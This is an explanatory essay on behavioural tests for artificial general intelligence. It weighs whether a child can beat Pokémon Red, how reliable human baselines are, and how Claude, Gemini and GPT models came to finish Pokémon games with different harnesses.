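# Behavioural tests proposed for artificial general intelligence, and whether a child can beat Pokémon

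## What would a test for general intelligence have to show?

Behavioural tests for artificial general intelligence are tasks meant to show whether a machine can think as broadly as a human, and not only do one job well. Proposed tests include holding a conversation, making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and finishing a video game. In early 2025, Anthropic's AI model Claude spent 78 hours in a single cave in the children's game Pokémon Red. Julian Bradshaw, in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025), judged that a six-year-old would do better. One reader replied that people get stuck on trivial obstacles too, and remembered failing to find the way out of the game's first room at the age of eight or nine.

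More footage could not have settled this, because the two sides disagreed about people at least as much as about Claude. It was also unclear what could be concluded if Claude finished the game. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026) describes how a later version did so in May 2026.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else is not AGI. A system would come much closer if it could learn bookkeeping, organic chemistry and an unfamiliar card game about as well as a person can.

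Artificial general intelligence has no agreed exact definition. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, describes a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Morris and colleagues (2024) ask for a wide range of tasks and for performance at or above human level. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, want a machine to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects all of these. It argues that human thinking is not really general, that the word "cognitive" leaves out physical skills such as walking, and that no system with finite resources could do so many things so well. These objections may be right about the word "general", but they make little difference to a tester, who still has to know how people perform because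 all three definitions compare the machine with people.

A behavioural test measures only what a system does, not how it works inside. A driving test is behavioural because the examiner assesses only how the learner drives. The pass mark is the level of performance needed to pass, such as "no serious faults" for a driver or "reach the end credits" for Pokémon. The human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people, called the reference group, on the same test. If 80 out of 100 random adults reached the credits within a month, the baseline for random adults would be 80%. It would presumably be higher for experienced players and lower for six-year-olds.

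Claude is a large language model, an AI model that learned to predict text, and often images too, and that can also act step by step towards a goal. At each step in the Pokémon runs, Claude received the state of the game, wrote out its reasoning and sent one or more button presses. The software around the model, called the harness, gives the model information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A harness can also make a game easier. Claude's harness, for example, highlighted the tiles the player's character could walk on and put text labels on items and characters.

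Memorisation is knowledge of a test that a model took from its training data. Pokémon is especially open to it because the internet has many walkthroughs (written guides to completing the game). In qingze's *The Brave Wanderer*, the model Claude Fable 5 played FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, and wrote "Oak's Parcel" in its notes 141 turns before the game had shown it the item.

### What passing proves and what failing proves

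Somebody who proposes a test for AGI may mean that passing is sufficient, so any machine that passes has AGI, or that passing is necessary, so any machine that fails lacks it. Failing a task can show that a machine lacks AGI even if passing the same task wouldn't show that it has AGI. People arguing about tests often shift from one claim to the other.

Researchers disagree about what the results of even the best-known test would show. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds text conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Diane Proudfoot, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, takes Turing to mean that doing well is sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might do badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Floridi and Chiriatti (2020)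 hold the reverse, that doing well is necessary but not sufficient.

Objections to the test target either the claim that passing is necessary for intelligence or the claim that it is sufficient. An intelligent alien might fail because it does not share our way of life or because it refuses to play games of pretence, but this is a problem only for the first claim. To challenge the second, a critic has to describe something that passes without being intelligent.

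In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described "Blockhead", a machine that looks like a human being but runs on an enormous table holding a response to every input it could meet. Its behaviour could match a person's over a whole lifetime, but Block said it had "all of the intelligence of a toaster". Some philosophers reply that Blockhead would have some intelligence, and others doubt that it could exist. Frank Tipler calculated that a person looking up the replies by hand would have to take down and return 100 million books in 100 seconds, which would require the output of 300 million large nuclear power plants. If the table is physically impossible to build, passing a test of open conversation keeps much of its value as evidence of intelligence.

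A memorised solution can beat a video game. Pokémon Red contains a vast number of possible situations, but a player needs only one path through them to finish the game. A recorded list of button presses, replayed from the same starting state on an emulator (software that imitates the original console), will reach the credits every time.

*RL Algorithm and Policy* describes a less extreme shortcut, a neural network that a small team trained by trial and error to beat Pokémon Red. It has about five million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), roughly a hundred thousand times fewer than the language model DeepSeek. It receives a shrunken picture of the screen and data straight from the game, including the number of the current map, the contents of the player's bag and a list of yes-or-no entries for story events. A network like this can finish Pokémon and still be unable to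 answer a question or play any other game, so finishing Pokémon is not sufficient for AGI.

Chess has the longer record. *The Universal Robot*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991), reported that Carnegie Mellon University had produced two desk-sized computers that played among the world's top 100, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. None of these machines had general intelligence, but failure at chess can still count against a machine. Most people can learn the rules and play a legal, if poor, game. An AI that could not do this after any amount of explanation would lack something that people have.

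What a failure shows depends on the pass mark. Failing to play a legal game of chess to the end is evidence against general intelligence, but failing to beat a grandmaster isn't, since almost everybody fails at that. Likewise, failing to finish Pokémon rules out AGI only if the people in the reference group would finish it.

Few testers need certainty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a weaker reading, on which a pass only makes intelligence more probable. By Bayes' rule, a test result multiplies the odds that a machine has AGI by the ratio of the result's probability if the machine has AGI to its probability if the machine does not.

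Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of people finish a game, so a machine on a par with people would fail 5% of the time, and that machines without AGI fail 90% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that a machine has AGI by 0.05/0.90, which cuts them to about an eighteenth. If only half of all people finish, a failure multiplies the odds by 0.50/0.90, which cuts them by less than half. A pass is weak evidence if narrow programs can also finish the game. If 90% of machines without AGI can pass, a pass raises the odds by at most a ninth.

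### Why "a child can do it" sounds decisive

In early 2025, Claude could already write working software but could not beat Pokémon, a game for schoolchildren. Moravec recalled a similar contrast from the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that did pure reasoning performed about as well as college freshmen, but even the best programs for controlling a robot needed hours to locate a handful of toy-sized blocks and lift them. They often failed completely, a performance he called "much worse than a six month old child".

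Twenty years later, the Carnegie Mellon chess computers still received their moves through a keyboard, because robotics could offer only a complicated and unreliable machine for handling the pieces. Moravec estimated that an average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable in perception, movement and common sense. The observation that things easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse, is now called Moravec's paradox.

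Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became very good at both. People overlook these skills because every human being and most animals have them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought that we are not very good at it but had no competition until computers arrived. In a 1997 passage reproduced in *AI: The Great Flood*, he pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and locomotion and social interaction on the peaks, where everyone lives. If that picture is right, the things a child does without effort are the hardest for a machine, and a child's game seems a more serious test of a machine than chess.

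The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputed the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published by AI as Normal Technology in January 2026. He points out that nobody has tested it, and that a fair test would have to include tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers leave those tasks out because they find them dull or hopeless, so the remaining tasks are bound to show the pattern. He also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because reasoning may not be a skill that a machine could have without the older abilities it builds on.

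The point about selection looks right, but it doesn't refute the more modest claim that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. That claim is enough for judging tests.

A narrow technique may solve a task that any child can do, just as one solved chess, so passing such a test may not show general intelligence. One of Narayanan's examples is recognising objects in pictures, which was for decades a standard case of something that children do easily and computers do badly. Around 2012 and 2013, deep learning, the method of training large neural networks, dramatically improved machines' performance. This improved computer vision but did not produce general intelligence.

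Moravec's explanation only partly fits Pokémon. Humans evolved long ago to recognise a doorway and remember the way back, but nobody evolved to understand the conventions of a 1990s console game. A commenter under Bradshaw's post who had helped to test games noted that they are intuitive only because designers watch people play and remove whatever leaves them stuck. The commenter argued that the games would be intuitive for AI models if the designers had tested them on AI models.

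Comparing a machine with a child is a legitimate way to set a bar that is low for people. If most six-year-olds finish the game, nearly all adults presumably could, and a machine that fails lacks an ability that most people have. But this argument needs evidence that most six-year-olds do finish the game.

### Three questions for any test

Writers disagree about what a machine must do to pass Turing's test. Turing did not specify how long his game should last or how many rounds it should have. He predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, and some writers treat this as the pass mark. Proudfoot notes that others require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the judge that it is the human. Still others compare the judge's errors with those made in a game where a man pretends to be a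 woman. The same conversations could therefore count as a pass by one standard and a failure by another.

A test would also have to show which machines have passed it and with what help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, the companion version of Red, a year before Claude finished Red, but it had a stronger harness. Memorised walkthroughs and training on the test itself are other kinds of help. Formal definitions can also leave open what help is allowed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sets out a way of judging claims about AGI, faults the well-educated-adult definition for not stating whether performance that depends on prompting is enough.

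A test would also have to show what share of which people would pass. The same paper rates that definition highly for naming its reference group. The commenters under Bradshaw's post disagreed about which group to use. One suggested people picked at random from anywhere on earth, and others preferred people who play video games, or capable adults who never have. Another proposed a person who had read everything on the internet about the game, which is closer to Claude's own position, and someone replied that this person should then have no hands or eyes. Each choice would give a different baseline. "Worse than a six-year-old" names a group, but doesn't say how many six-year-olds finish the game. One commenter wished for a livestream of a single six-year-old playing Pokémon without the internet or any other help, which would be a start.

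## Can a child beat Pokémon?

Pokémon Red was released in the United States in 1998 for the Game Boy, Nintendo's handheld console, and millions of children played it. The Game Boy had no internet connection, so nobody could count how many of them finished the game, or record how old they were and who helped them. Claims about children and Pokémon are therefore based mostly on adults' memories and on evidence about other games.

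### What the player has to do

The player controls a boy who leaves home to catch and train creatures called Pokémon. To reach the credits, the player must defeat eight gym leaders, who each award a badge, and then beat five strong opponents in a row. *The Pokemon Walkthrough Project*, an online guide, splits the game into 300 steps, 40 of which lead to the first badge.

Nearly all the guidance in a Pokémon game is text. A character may mention only once where to go next, and the game keeps no list of tasks. Two people who commented under *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* had played Pokémon games in languages they couldn't read. One pressed buttons until something happened, tried a healing potion on a Pokémon in full health and believed for some time that potions did nothing. The other, aged about six, used knowledge of earlier games to play a Japanese copy of Pokémon Silver reasonably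 well, until a character who spoke only Japanese blocked a bridge. The child looked for a way round, then gave up until the American version came out.

The screen shows an area ten squares wide and nine high, so the player has to remember everything outside it. Caves and buildings have several floors connected by ladders, stairs or teleporters. Mt. Moon, the cave where Claude spent its 78 hours, comes between the first badge and the second.

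The player can carry six Pokémon with up to four moves each, and has to learn which attacks work against which opponents. A child who starts with the fire-type Charmander soon meets a gym leader whose rock-type Pokémon resist fire. Borrowing a strong Pokémon from a friend doesn't help much. According to StrategyWiki, a game-guide site, a traded Pokémon whose level is too high for the player's badges falls asleep at the start of every battle, and each badge raises the limit by only about ten levels.

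Some obstacles are puzzles. In the third gym, the player has to find two switches in neighbouring rubbish bins, and a wrong guess for the second resets the first. Near the end, in a cave called Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches to open barriers. Pushing boulders requires a move called Strength, which the warden of a safari park gives the player in return for his lost gold teeth.

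Other errands make sense only hours later. Guards at the gates of Saffron City turn the player back and mention that they are thirsty. The player can later buy drinks from a machine on the roof of a department store in another city, and a guard who is given one lets the player through. A character called Bill gives the player a ticket for a ship, and the ship's captain provides the move for cutting down a small tree in front of the third gym. One of Claude's early runs ended because the model never worked out that it had to talk to Bill.

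Losing a battle doesn't end the game, though. The player goes back to the last place of healing with half the money and can try again. But luck alone is not enough. Bradshaw's post at first repeated a friend's belief that random button presses would eventually finish the game. He withdrew the claim after commenters pointed out that this would take an absurd amount of time and that a random player could make winning almost impossible, for example by throwing away Pokémon it needed.

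### The argument about the six-year-old

Bradshaw wrote in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was on its third attempt at the game. Anthropic had published a graph showing that the model earned three badges in about 35,000 actions. On the livestream, Claude was taking roughly 12,000 actions every 48 hours, so Bradshaw estimated that the three badges had taken perhaps 140 hours. He wrote that the average human can beat the whole game in 26 hours. He blamed Claude's poor memory and poor executive function, the ability to hold several goals at once, rank them and notice when a plan isn't working. On the third attempt, for example, Claude lost a battle, wrongly concluded that it had already got through Mt. Moon and deleted its notes on the route. Bradshaw took the 26-hour figure from a website and gave no source for his claim about the six-year-old.

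The reader who got stuck in the first room at age eight or nine explained that the exit is a carpet, and the player has to stand on it and press down. An older model, Claude 3.0 Sonnet, had failed in the same place. The reader said the problem was so common that the designers of FireRed, the remake, made the carpet stick out a little. Players on Reddit remembered similar mistakes. One took the exit of a forest for a wall and kept wandering. Another reached Mt. Moon, saw the whole team faint, assumed the game was lost and deleted the saved file.

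Adults get stuck too. The same commenter said that people who rarely play video games often get stuck in the tutorial, because designers communicate through conventions that only regular players know. Another reader and their college-educated wife had recently got stuck in Lego Star Wars and had to search the internet for the answer. Players encounter only the sticking points that remain after the designers' testing.

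Children can also ask for help, while Claude had nobody to ask. The first commenter described a seven-year-old's method as "get frustrated and cry until my mom took pity and helped", and added that this was an exaggeration. In Kotaku's *Pokémon Let's Go Helped Me Connect With My Son*, a seven-year-old asks to join a Pokémon game his father is already playing. A family that finishes the game this way may truthfully say that the boy beat it, without knowing how far he could have got alone.

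Bradshaw replied that people are much better at getting unstuck, because they try new things and learn from mistakes. The commenter who had played without knowing English agreed, saying that a child who fails a battle five times in much the same way suspects that something is wrong and tries something else. Claude often didn't change its approach. One viewer saw it write that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed" there was no way through a wall, then try the same wall again whenever it came past. The viewer thought this happened because Claude never got impatient.

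Claude also had an advantage over most children because it had read the walkthroughs. Bradshaw compared its knowledge of Pokémon to a hardcore gamer's. But Claude did not use this knowledge reliably. It knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City and looked for a way along it that avoided Mt. Moon, although the route continues on the far side of the cave. For this reason, the livestream's creator had told Claude to trust its notes over its instincts. Another reader doubted that being unable to get help online could explain spending more than 50 hours in one cave.

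The same reader argued that Pokémon is a game made for children to play and beat, but allowed that age six "might be pushing the lower bound". Its commercial success suggests that it isn't too hard for most of its audience to enjoy. Bulbapedia's *Pokémon Red and Blue Versions* lists an official age rating of E for "everyone", but that rating is based on content such as violence, not difficulty, so it isn't evidence that a child can beat the game.

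By the end of the discussion, the first commenter had partly conceded. They said that "worse than a 9 year old" would have been hard to object to, and that Claude's memory, especially its visual memory, did seem worse than a six-year-old's, though its executive function might be at human level. The two sides' age comparisons then differed by about three years, but they still disagreed about the cause of Claude's difficulties. Both relied on recollections alone, and people who gave up on Pokémon as children are probably less likely to be discussing it 25 years later.

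### Where the 26 hours come from

The figure comes from HowLongToBeat, a website where players report how long a game took them. In January 2024 the games site Game Rant cited the same HowLongToBeat figure of 26 hours for the main story of Red and Blue. Game Rant listed 25½ hours for the shortest main games in the series and 41 for the longest, so Red is a fairly short Pokémon game. It also noted that early players had few guides, so they relied on trial and error and sometimes took much longer than they needed.

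The Ringer's *Why no one knows how long video games are* explains how the website works. Randy Gleason, an IT technician in Minnesota, started it in 2011 to find out which of his unplayed games he could finish in a few free hours. Users submit their completion times in one of three categories: the main story only, the story with some extras, or everything in the game. Gleason considers an average reliable once it has 15 entries, although it can take longer to settle because the fastest players submit first.

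Only people who finish have a time to report, and only some of them report it. This selection effect makes the people in the sample unlike the group they are supposed to represent. A child who was eight in 1998 was about 21 when the website opened, so most of the entries for Red probably come from adults who were either remembering the game or replaying it when they already knew about the carpet.

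The average finishing time on a website where players log their own times can be well below the average for everyone who finishes. Suppose 1,000 people start the game and 600 give up. Of the 400 who finish, 200 are experienced players who take 24 hours on average, and 200 are beginners who take 50. Experienced players are more interested in such websites, so 48 of them log a time, but only four beginners do. The website's average is then (48 × 24 + 4 × 50) ÷ 52 = 26 hours, while the average for everyone who finished is 37 hours. Most of the people who started have no finishing time, so neither average includes them, and the website's would still be 26 hours if 6,000 people had given up instead of 600.

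One commenter made this objection to Bradshaw more bluntly, doubting that even half of the people who had played a Pokémon game had completed it. Bradshaw agreed that the website leans towards gamers, but said its figure was the most objective he could find and roughly matched his own time as a child. He also thought dedicated players were a fair comparison, because Claude never quits and has so much information about the game. The commenter mostly accepted this, but said the average still omits dedicated players who failed, and probably some who were embarrassed by their times. The 26 hours is a decent estimate of how long the game takes somebody who can play it, but it isn't evidence of how many children can.

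### How many players finish their games

Newer platforms do record who finishes a game, through achievements, which are digital badges for events such as completing the story. They also publish the percentage of players who have each one. Bailey and Miyata (2017), in *Analyzing Video Game Completion Achievements Implications for Game Project Scope*, used these percentages from Steam, a large online store for computer games. Of the 825 games they checked, 412 had an achievement for finishing the story with no other conditions. On average, 14% of players had earned it, and the median was 10%. Only nine games had a completion rate above 50%.

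Players are more likely to finish better games. Belancic (2025), in *Hardly anyone finishes games*, looked at 100 of the top-rated games of 2023 and 2024 and found an average completion rate of 38.8%. Longer games had slightly lower rates, but the correlation was only −0.24, so length accounts for about 6% of the variation. Baldur's Gate III, a role-playing game of about 70 hours, had a rate of 22.9%, while Like a Dragon: Infinite Wealth, at 57.5 hours, had a rate of 50.6%. Only 8.5% of players of the latest Call of Duty finished its short solo campaign, presumably because most had bought it to play against other people.

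These figures don't include Pokémon. Belancic left out games exclusive to the Nintendo Switch because they have no achievements, and the Game Boy had none either. There seems to be no public completion rate for Pokémon Red for players of any age.

A completion rate gives only the minimum share of players who are able to finish a game. If 39% finish, at least 39% are able to, and the true share may be far higher, because people who stop for lack of time or interest haven't shown that they couldn't finish. Bailey and Miyata cite an earlier analysis of Steam in which owners had never opened 26% of their games and had played 45%, including the unopened ones, for less than an hour. Belancic blames lack of time and the number of new games, about 19,000 of which appeared on Steam in 2024. A child in 1998 with one cartridge and a long car journey also had more reason to persist than an adult with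 hundreds of unplayed games.

The figures are a better argument against trusting memories. In a poll attached to Belancic's article, 58% of readers said they finished all or most of the games they bought. They weren't the people whose achievements he had counted, so some may well have been right. But an impression that "everybody" at school finished Pokémon could easily be far off.

### What experiments have found

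Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of children playing Pokémon. *Initiation Rites*, a book chapter by Sefton-Green, is about one small boy and Pokémon, but a single child can't provide a baseline. Studies of other games show how much age and experience can matter.

*Developmental Differences in Children's Problem-Solving Approaches During Educational Digital Game Play* (Sahni, 2023) found that American sixth and seventh graders (about 11 to 13 years old) did significantly better at an educational game than fourth and fifth graders (about 9 to 11). If two years make a visible difference at that age, it matters whether the child in the claim is six or nine.

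*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compares adults, children and AI agents in an open-world game called Crafter. The experimenters gave the players no goals and showed them no score, to see how they would explore. On average, adults did better than children on four of the five measures. Children who explored less broadly also tended to explore less deeply, with a correlation of 0.51, and the pattern was clearest among the lowest scorers. The paper's explanation is that some children were poor at exploring. A typical child's performance may therefore be a bad guide to what nearly all children can do.

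Shokeen (2024) found that players aged 11 to 14 solving puzzles in a game used both their experience of earlier games and the game's own instructions, hints and feedback. A six-year-old whose first game is Pokémon Red has only what the game itself provides, and much of that is text. According to Fordham University, the psychologist Fran Blumberg asked middle-school children, and later adults, to talk aloud while playing Sonic the Hedgehog for 20 minutes. Among other things, she looked for remarks about being stuck.

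The most detailed experiment on the prior knowledge people bring to a new game used adults. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a small platform game where the player must fetch a key and reach a door without touching spikes or an enemy. They made versions with the same layout and solution but different graphics or controls. For each version, they recruited a separate group of 120 players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The players knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but nobody told them the goal. They had up to 30 minutes and earned a dollar for finishing.

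| What the players met | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an odd sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as fire instead of ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Misleading empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
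| Plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original version, nearly all players went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. So many people quit the hardest version that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment to $2.25. Many participants said they could solve it only by memorising it. The 20-minute average presumably leaves out those who quit, as the 26 hours for Pokémon does, so it probably understates the difficulty.

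To check that the changed versions weren't just harder to see, the researchers tried similar changes on a smaller game with a program that learned by trial and error. Hiding what objects were, or which surfaces could bear weight, did not significantly affect the program's performance. In an earlier pair of games, people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal graphics and 6,500 with altered ones, while the program needed about four million for each version. People were fast because they already knew what keys, doors and ladders are for.

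This helps explain why there are stories of children both failing and succeeding at Pokémon. The carpet in the first room is a door that doesn't look like one, so a child fails there for the same reason adults failed with the plain blocks. Most of the other doors and ladders in the game look like what they are, so the child gets through them. Dubey and colleagues also note that infants seem to have some notion of separate objects at two months and can usually recognise individual objects quickly by the age of two. A six-year-old would therefore have most of the visual knowledge that mattered in the experiment, but not the reading ability or the experience of games.

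The experiment also suggests that poor vision may explain some of Claude's trouble. Claude had learned from text what a ladder is for, but several commenters thought it saw the screen poorly, so an ordinary screen may have been a little like the masked versions were for people. If so, a six-year-old's advantage would come partly from better eyesight, and Bradshaw's diagnosis of poor planning would be too simple. The experiment shows that intelligent people can play very badly when they can't tell what they are looking at, but it tested adults on a two-minute platform game, so it can't settle the question for a 26-hour role-playing game.

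### Which children, and with how much help?

Some children certainly finish Pokémon Red. Bradshaw and many other adults remember finishing it as children, and the game's commercial success would be surprising if hardly any of its young players could. Some probably finished it alone, since guides were harder to find in 1998.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that most children who start the game finish it. Completion rates for other games make it doubtful, although those rates come mainly from older players and from people who lost interest. A more plausible claim is that most children of about nine or ten could finish if they kept going and had the usual help from friends, parents or a guide, but nobody has measured this either. The claim is weakest for six-year-olds without help, many of whom are still learning to read.

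Bradshaw's verdict was a weaker claim than any of these, because he was comparing only progress through the game. To do better than Claude did in March 2025, a six-year-old would have to get out of Mt. Moon in less than 78 hours, or earn three badges in less than 140. Many could probably do that, particularly if somebody read the text to them. That would show that Claude played worse than a young child at the time, but not that the child could reach the credits.

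## How did language models come to finish Pokémon?

When Bradshaw compared Claude with a six-year-old in March 2025, no large language model had finished a Pokémon game. By June 2026, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had, and one of them had played from screenshots alone. The models had improved a lot, but developers had also kept changing the harnesses, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from each.

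### From the first house to the credits

David Hershey, who helps Anthropic's customers build their own AI agents, started Claude Plays Pokémon as a side project around June 2024, when the company released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, it was a big deal early on if Claude left the hero's house and found Professor Oak, who hands out the first Pokémon. The project was partly inspired by Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 livestream in which 1.16 million viewers steered a single game of Pokémon Red by typing button presses into a chat. They finished in about 392 hours, or just over 16 days.

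Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges in Anthropic's own test and never won more. Its public run also ended at three, after more than 200,000 actions.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first language model to finish a Pokémon game. Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, began streaming Gemini Plays Pokémon on 28 March 2025, and the model finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May after 813 hours. Zhang changed the harness during the run as difficulties arose. Later that month he started again with a newer version of the model and a fixed harness, and Gemini finished in 406.5 hours.

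TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 finished the game in 6,470 steps in August 2025, compared with 18,184 for the company's earlier model o3. By the end of the year GPT-5.1 had finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer and more complicated sequel, in 108 hours.

Claude fell behind in the contest that Anthropic had started. Four successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same part of the story more quickly, then got stuck there. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was the first Claude to win all eight badges, but it couldn't get through Victory Road, the cave before the final battles. It had taken more than 230,000 steps when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which started a new game. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps but stayed there for months. Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 325 hours.

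A month later, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten FireRed with a "minimal, vision-only harness", meaning the model learned about the game only from screenshots and its own notes. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with extra tools. Bradshaw put Fable 5's time at just over 50 hours, about an hour faster than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had a much more helpful harness. People take around 30 hours, according to a self-reported average of the sort discussed above.

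There is less public evidence for this run than for the livestreams. Anthropic released two short, edited videos instead of a full recording, and soon took one of them down. But the blogger qingze, in *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, got Fable 5 to the first badge with a similar set-up in 1,785 turns for $65.40. This makes Anthropic's result believable, although the model was plainly using what it had memorised of published walkthroughs.

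### One step of play

In the Claude, Gemini and GPT projects, the emulator pauses Pokémon after each action until the model chooses the next one, which can take minutes. The model therefore sees still images rather than video.

The harness sends the model a screenshot, usually with text. Much of this text comes from the game's memory, where the emulator can read the player's exact position or the health of each Pokémon. The model also receives its own notes and a record of its recent steps. It writes out some reasoning, perhaps that the door above must be the gym, and chooses an action. This may be one or more button presses, an edit to the notes or a request to walk to a particular square. The harness carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and begins again.

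The record of past steps soon becomes too long for the model to read. The model then writes a summary, the harness deletes the older steps, and play continues from the summary and the notes. Playing the game doesn't change the model itself, so it loses anything it didn't write down. Viewers have compared Claude to a person who can't form new memories and has to rely on written reminders.

Claude also receives a fixed set of instructions. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, an outside description of the project, quotes Anthropic as calling them mostly tips on using the tools, with a few reminders, such as one telling Claude not to trust its own knowledge. Gemini's knowledge was unreliable too. It spent part of its first run looking for Tea, an item that PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokemon* notes is in the remake but not in the original game. Telling Gemini to play as somebody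 completely new to the game seems to have reduced such mistakes in its second run.

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes how the projects' harnesses differed in mid-2025. Claude's harness gave the model its location, the walkable squares and the state of its team, and could find a path to a chosen square. GPT's included the colours of the squares, which the model used to build its own map. Gemini's listed the position of every object and whether each square could be crossed, and let the model write and run programs.

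### What each aid replaces

Most of the aids do a job that a human player does without thinking about it.

| Aid | What it does | What the model no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the game's memory | Describes squares, objects and characters in text | Recognise them on the screen |
| Minimap | Shows the areas already explored | Remember where it has been |
| Pathfinder | Works out a route to a chosen place | Plan a way round obstacles |
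| Critic | Has a second copy of the model review recent play | Notice that it is stuck |
| Zoom | Enlarges part of the screen | Make out small details in the full picture |
| Saved screenshots | Keep pictures of earlier scenes | Remember what things look like |

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon relying mostly on text from the game's memory rather than on screenshots. During one part of the run, Zhang removed the screenshots and left only the text, and the model played about as well as before.

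The minimap gave Gemini goals as well as information. Gemini tended to head for unexplored areas on the map, which kept it moving. After finishing the game, it went back into Mt. Moon and got lost, apparently because it had already explored the cave and the map no longer showed anywhere new to go.

Gemini's pathfinder was another copy of Gemini with special instructions, and it found routes of up to 150 actions through mazes. A similar helper solved the boulder puzzles in Victory Road. In a sense the model planned for itself, but a person had decided that mazes and boulders needed separate helpers and had written their instructions. The general instructions also included advice, such as using the move Surf when a long route crosses water.

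Viewers asked Zhang whether this was cheating. He answered on the project's information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), that his changes improved the model's general reasoning and never included a walkthrough. He admitted one exception, when he told Gemini to speak to a certain enemy twice to get a key. He also said that Claude's harness had been refined in similar ways out of public view. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* objected that Zhang was still adjusting the harness during the run, so Gemini and Claude could not be compared directly.

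The second run dealt with part of this objection, because nobody changed anything during it. But Zhang had developed the fixed harness by watching Gemini fail at the same game, so it contained answers to problems he already knew about. Playing Blue with a harness built for a different game would have been a harder test.

Zhang later removed many of the aids that had made Gemini's first victory controversial. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that by early 2026 Gemini had finished Blue again without the minimap, the prepared helpers or the data on which squares could be crossed, about two months before Opus 4.7 finished Red. Gemini could still write its own pathfinding programs, but according to the post, its harness was comparable to Claude's.

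The clearest measurement of what a harness adds comes from Pokémon battles, which Karten and colleagues studied separately from the adventure. They estimated each model's chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, scored 29% when it chose its moves unaided and 53% with a harness that searched through possible moves. The much larger Gemini 3 Flash, one of the best models available, scored 71% unaided, so the harness closed more than half of the gap between them.

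### The card key

Silph Co. is a large office building with locked doors, and the player needs the Card Key to open them. The key lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building and, like most items in the game, appears on screen as just a small ball. Opus 4.5 took about 29,000 steps to reach the building, then spent just over 50,000 steps inside.

Poor visual recognition was part of the problem. Opus 4.5 regularly missed items on the ground, although the harness gave each one a small text label. When it did notice the key, it often mistook the ball that represented it for a character with nothing useful to say.

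Opus 4.5 had also come to treat items on the ground as worthless. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, no other version of Claude did this as strongly. It therefore walked past items while searching for a key that was itself lying on the ground. The building had too many floors for it to track in its notes, so it spent weeks rechecking the same ones. Then, on one trip, it picked up the key for no obvious reason.

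Claude's decisive error was its belief about items, which it never tested, though a test would have taken one button press. A child who picks up every ball out of curiosity would get the key without a plan. Better vision would have helped, but Claude already knew from the label that something was there. A better memory would have shortened the search but not ended it, because Claude had already been past the key and rejected it.

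Opus 4.7 had a different problem in the same building. It mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt and couldn't work out where to use the key. It gave up fairly soon, did something else and solved the problem when it came back.

### The floor switches in Victory Road

In Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto switches, which are circles on the ground. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* argues that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 couldn't see them. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach. Later puzzles had more squares to try, and the model began to doubt that a switch existed.

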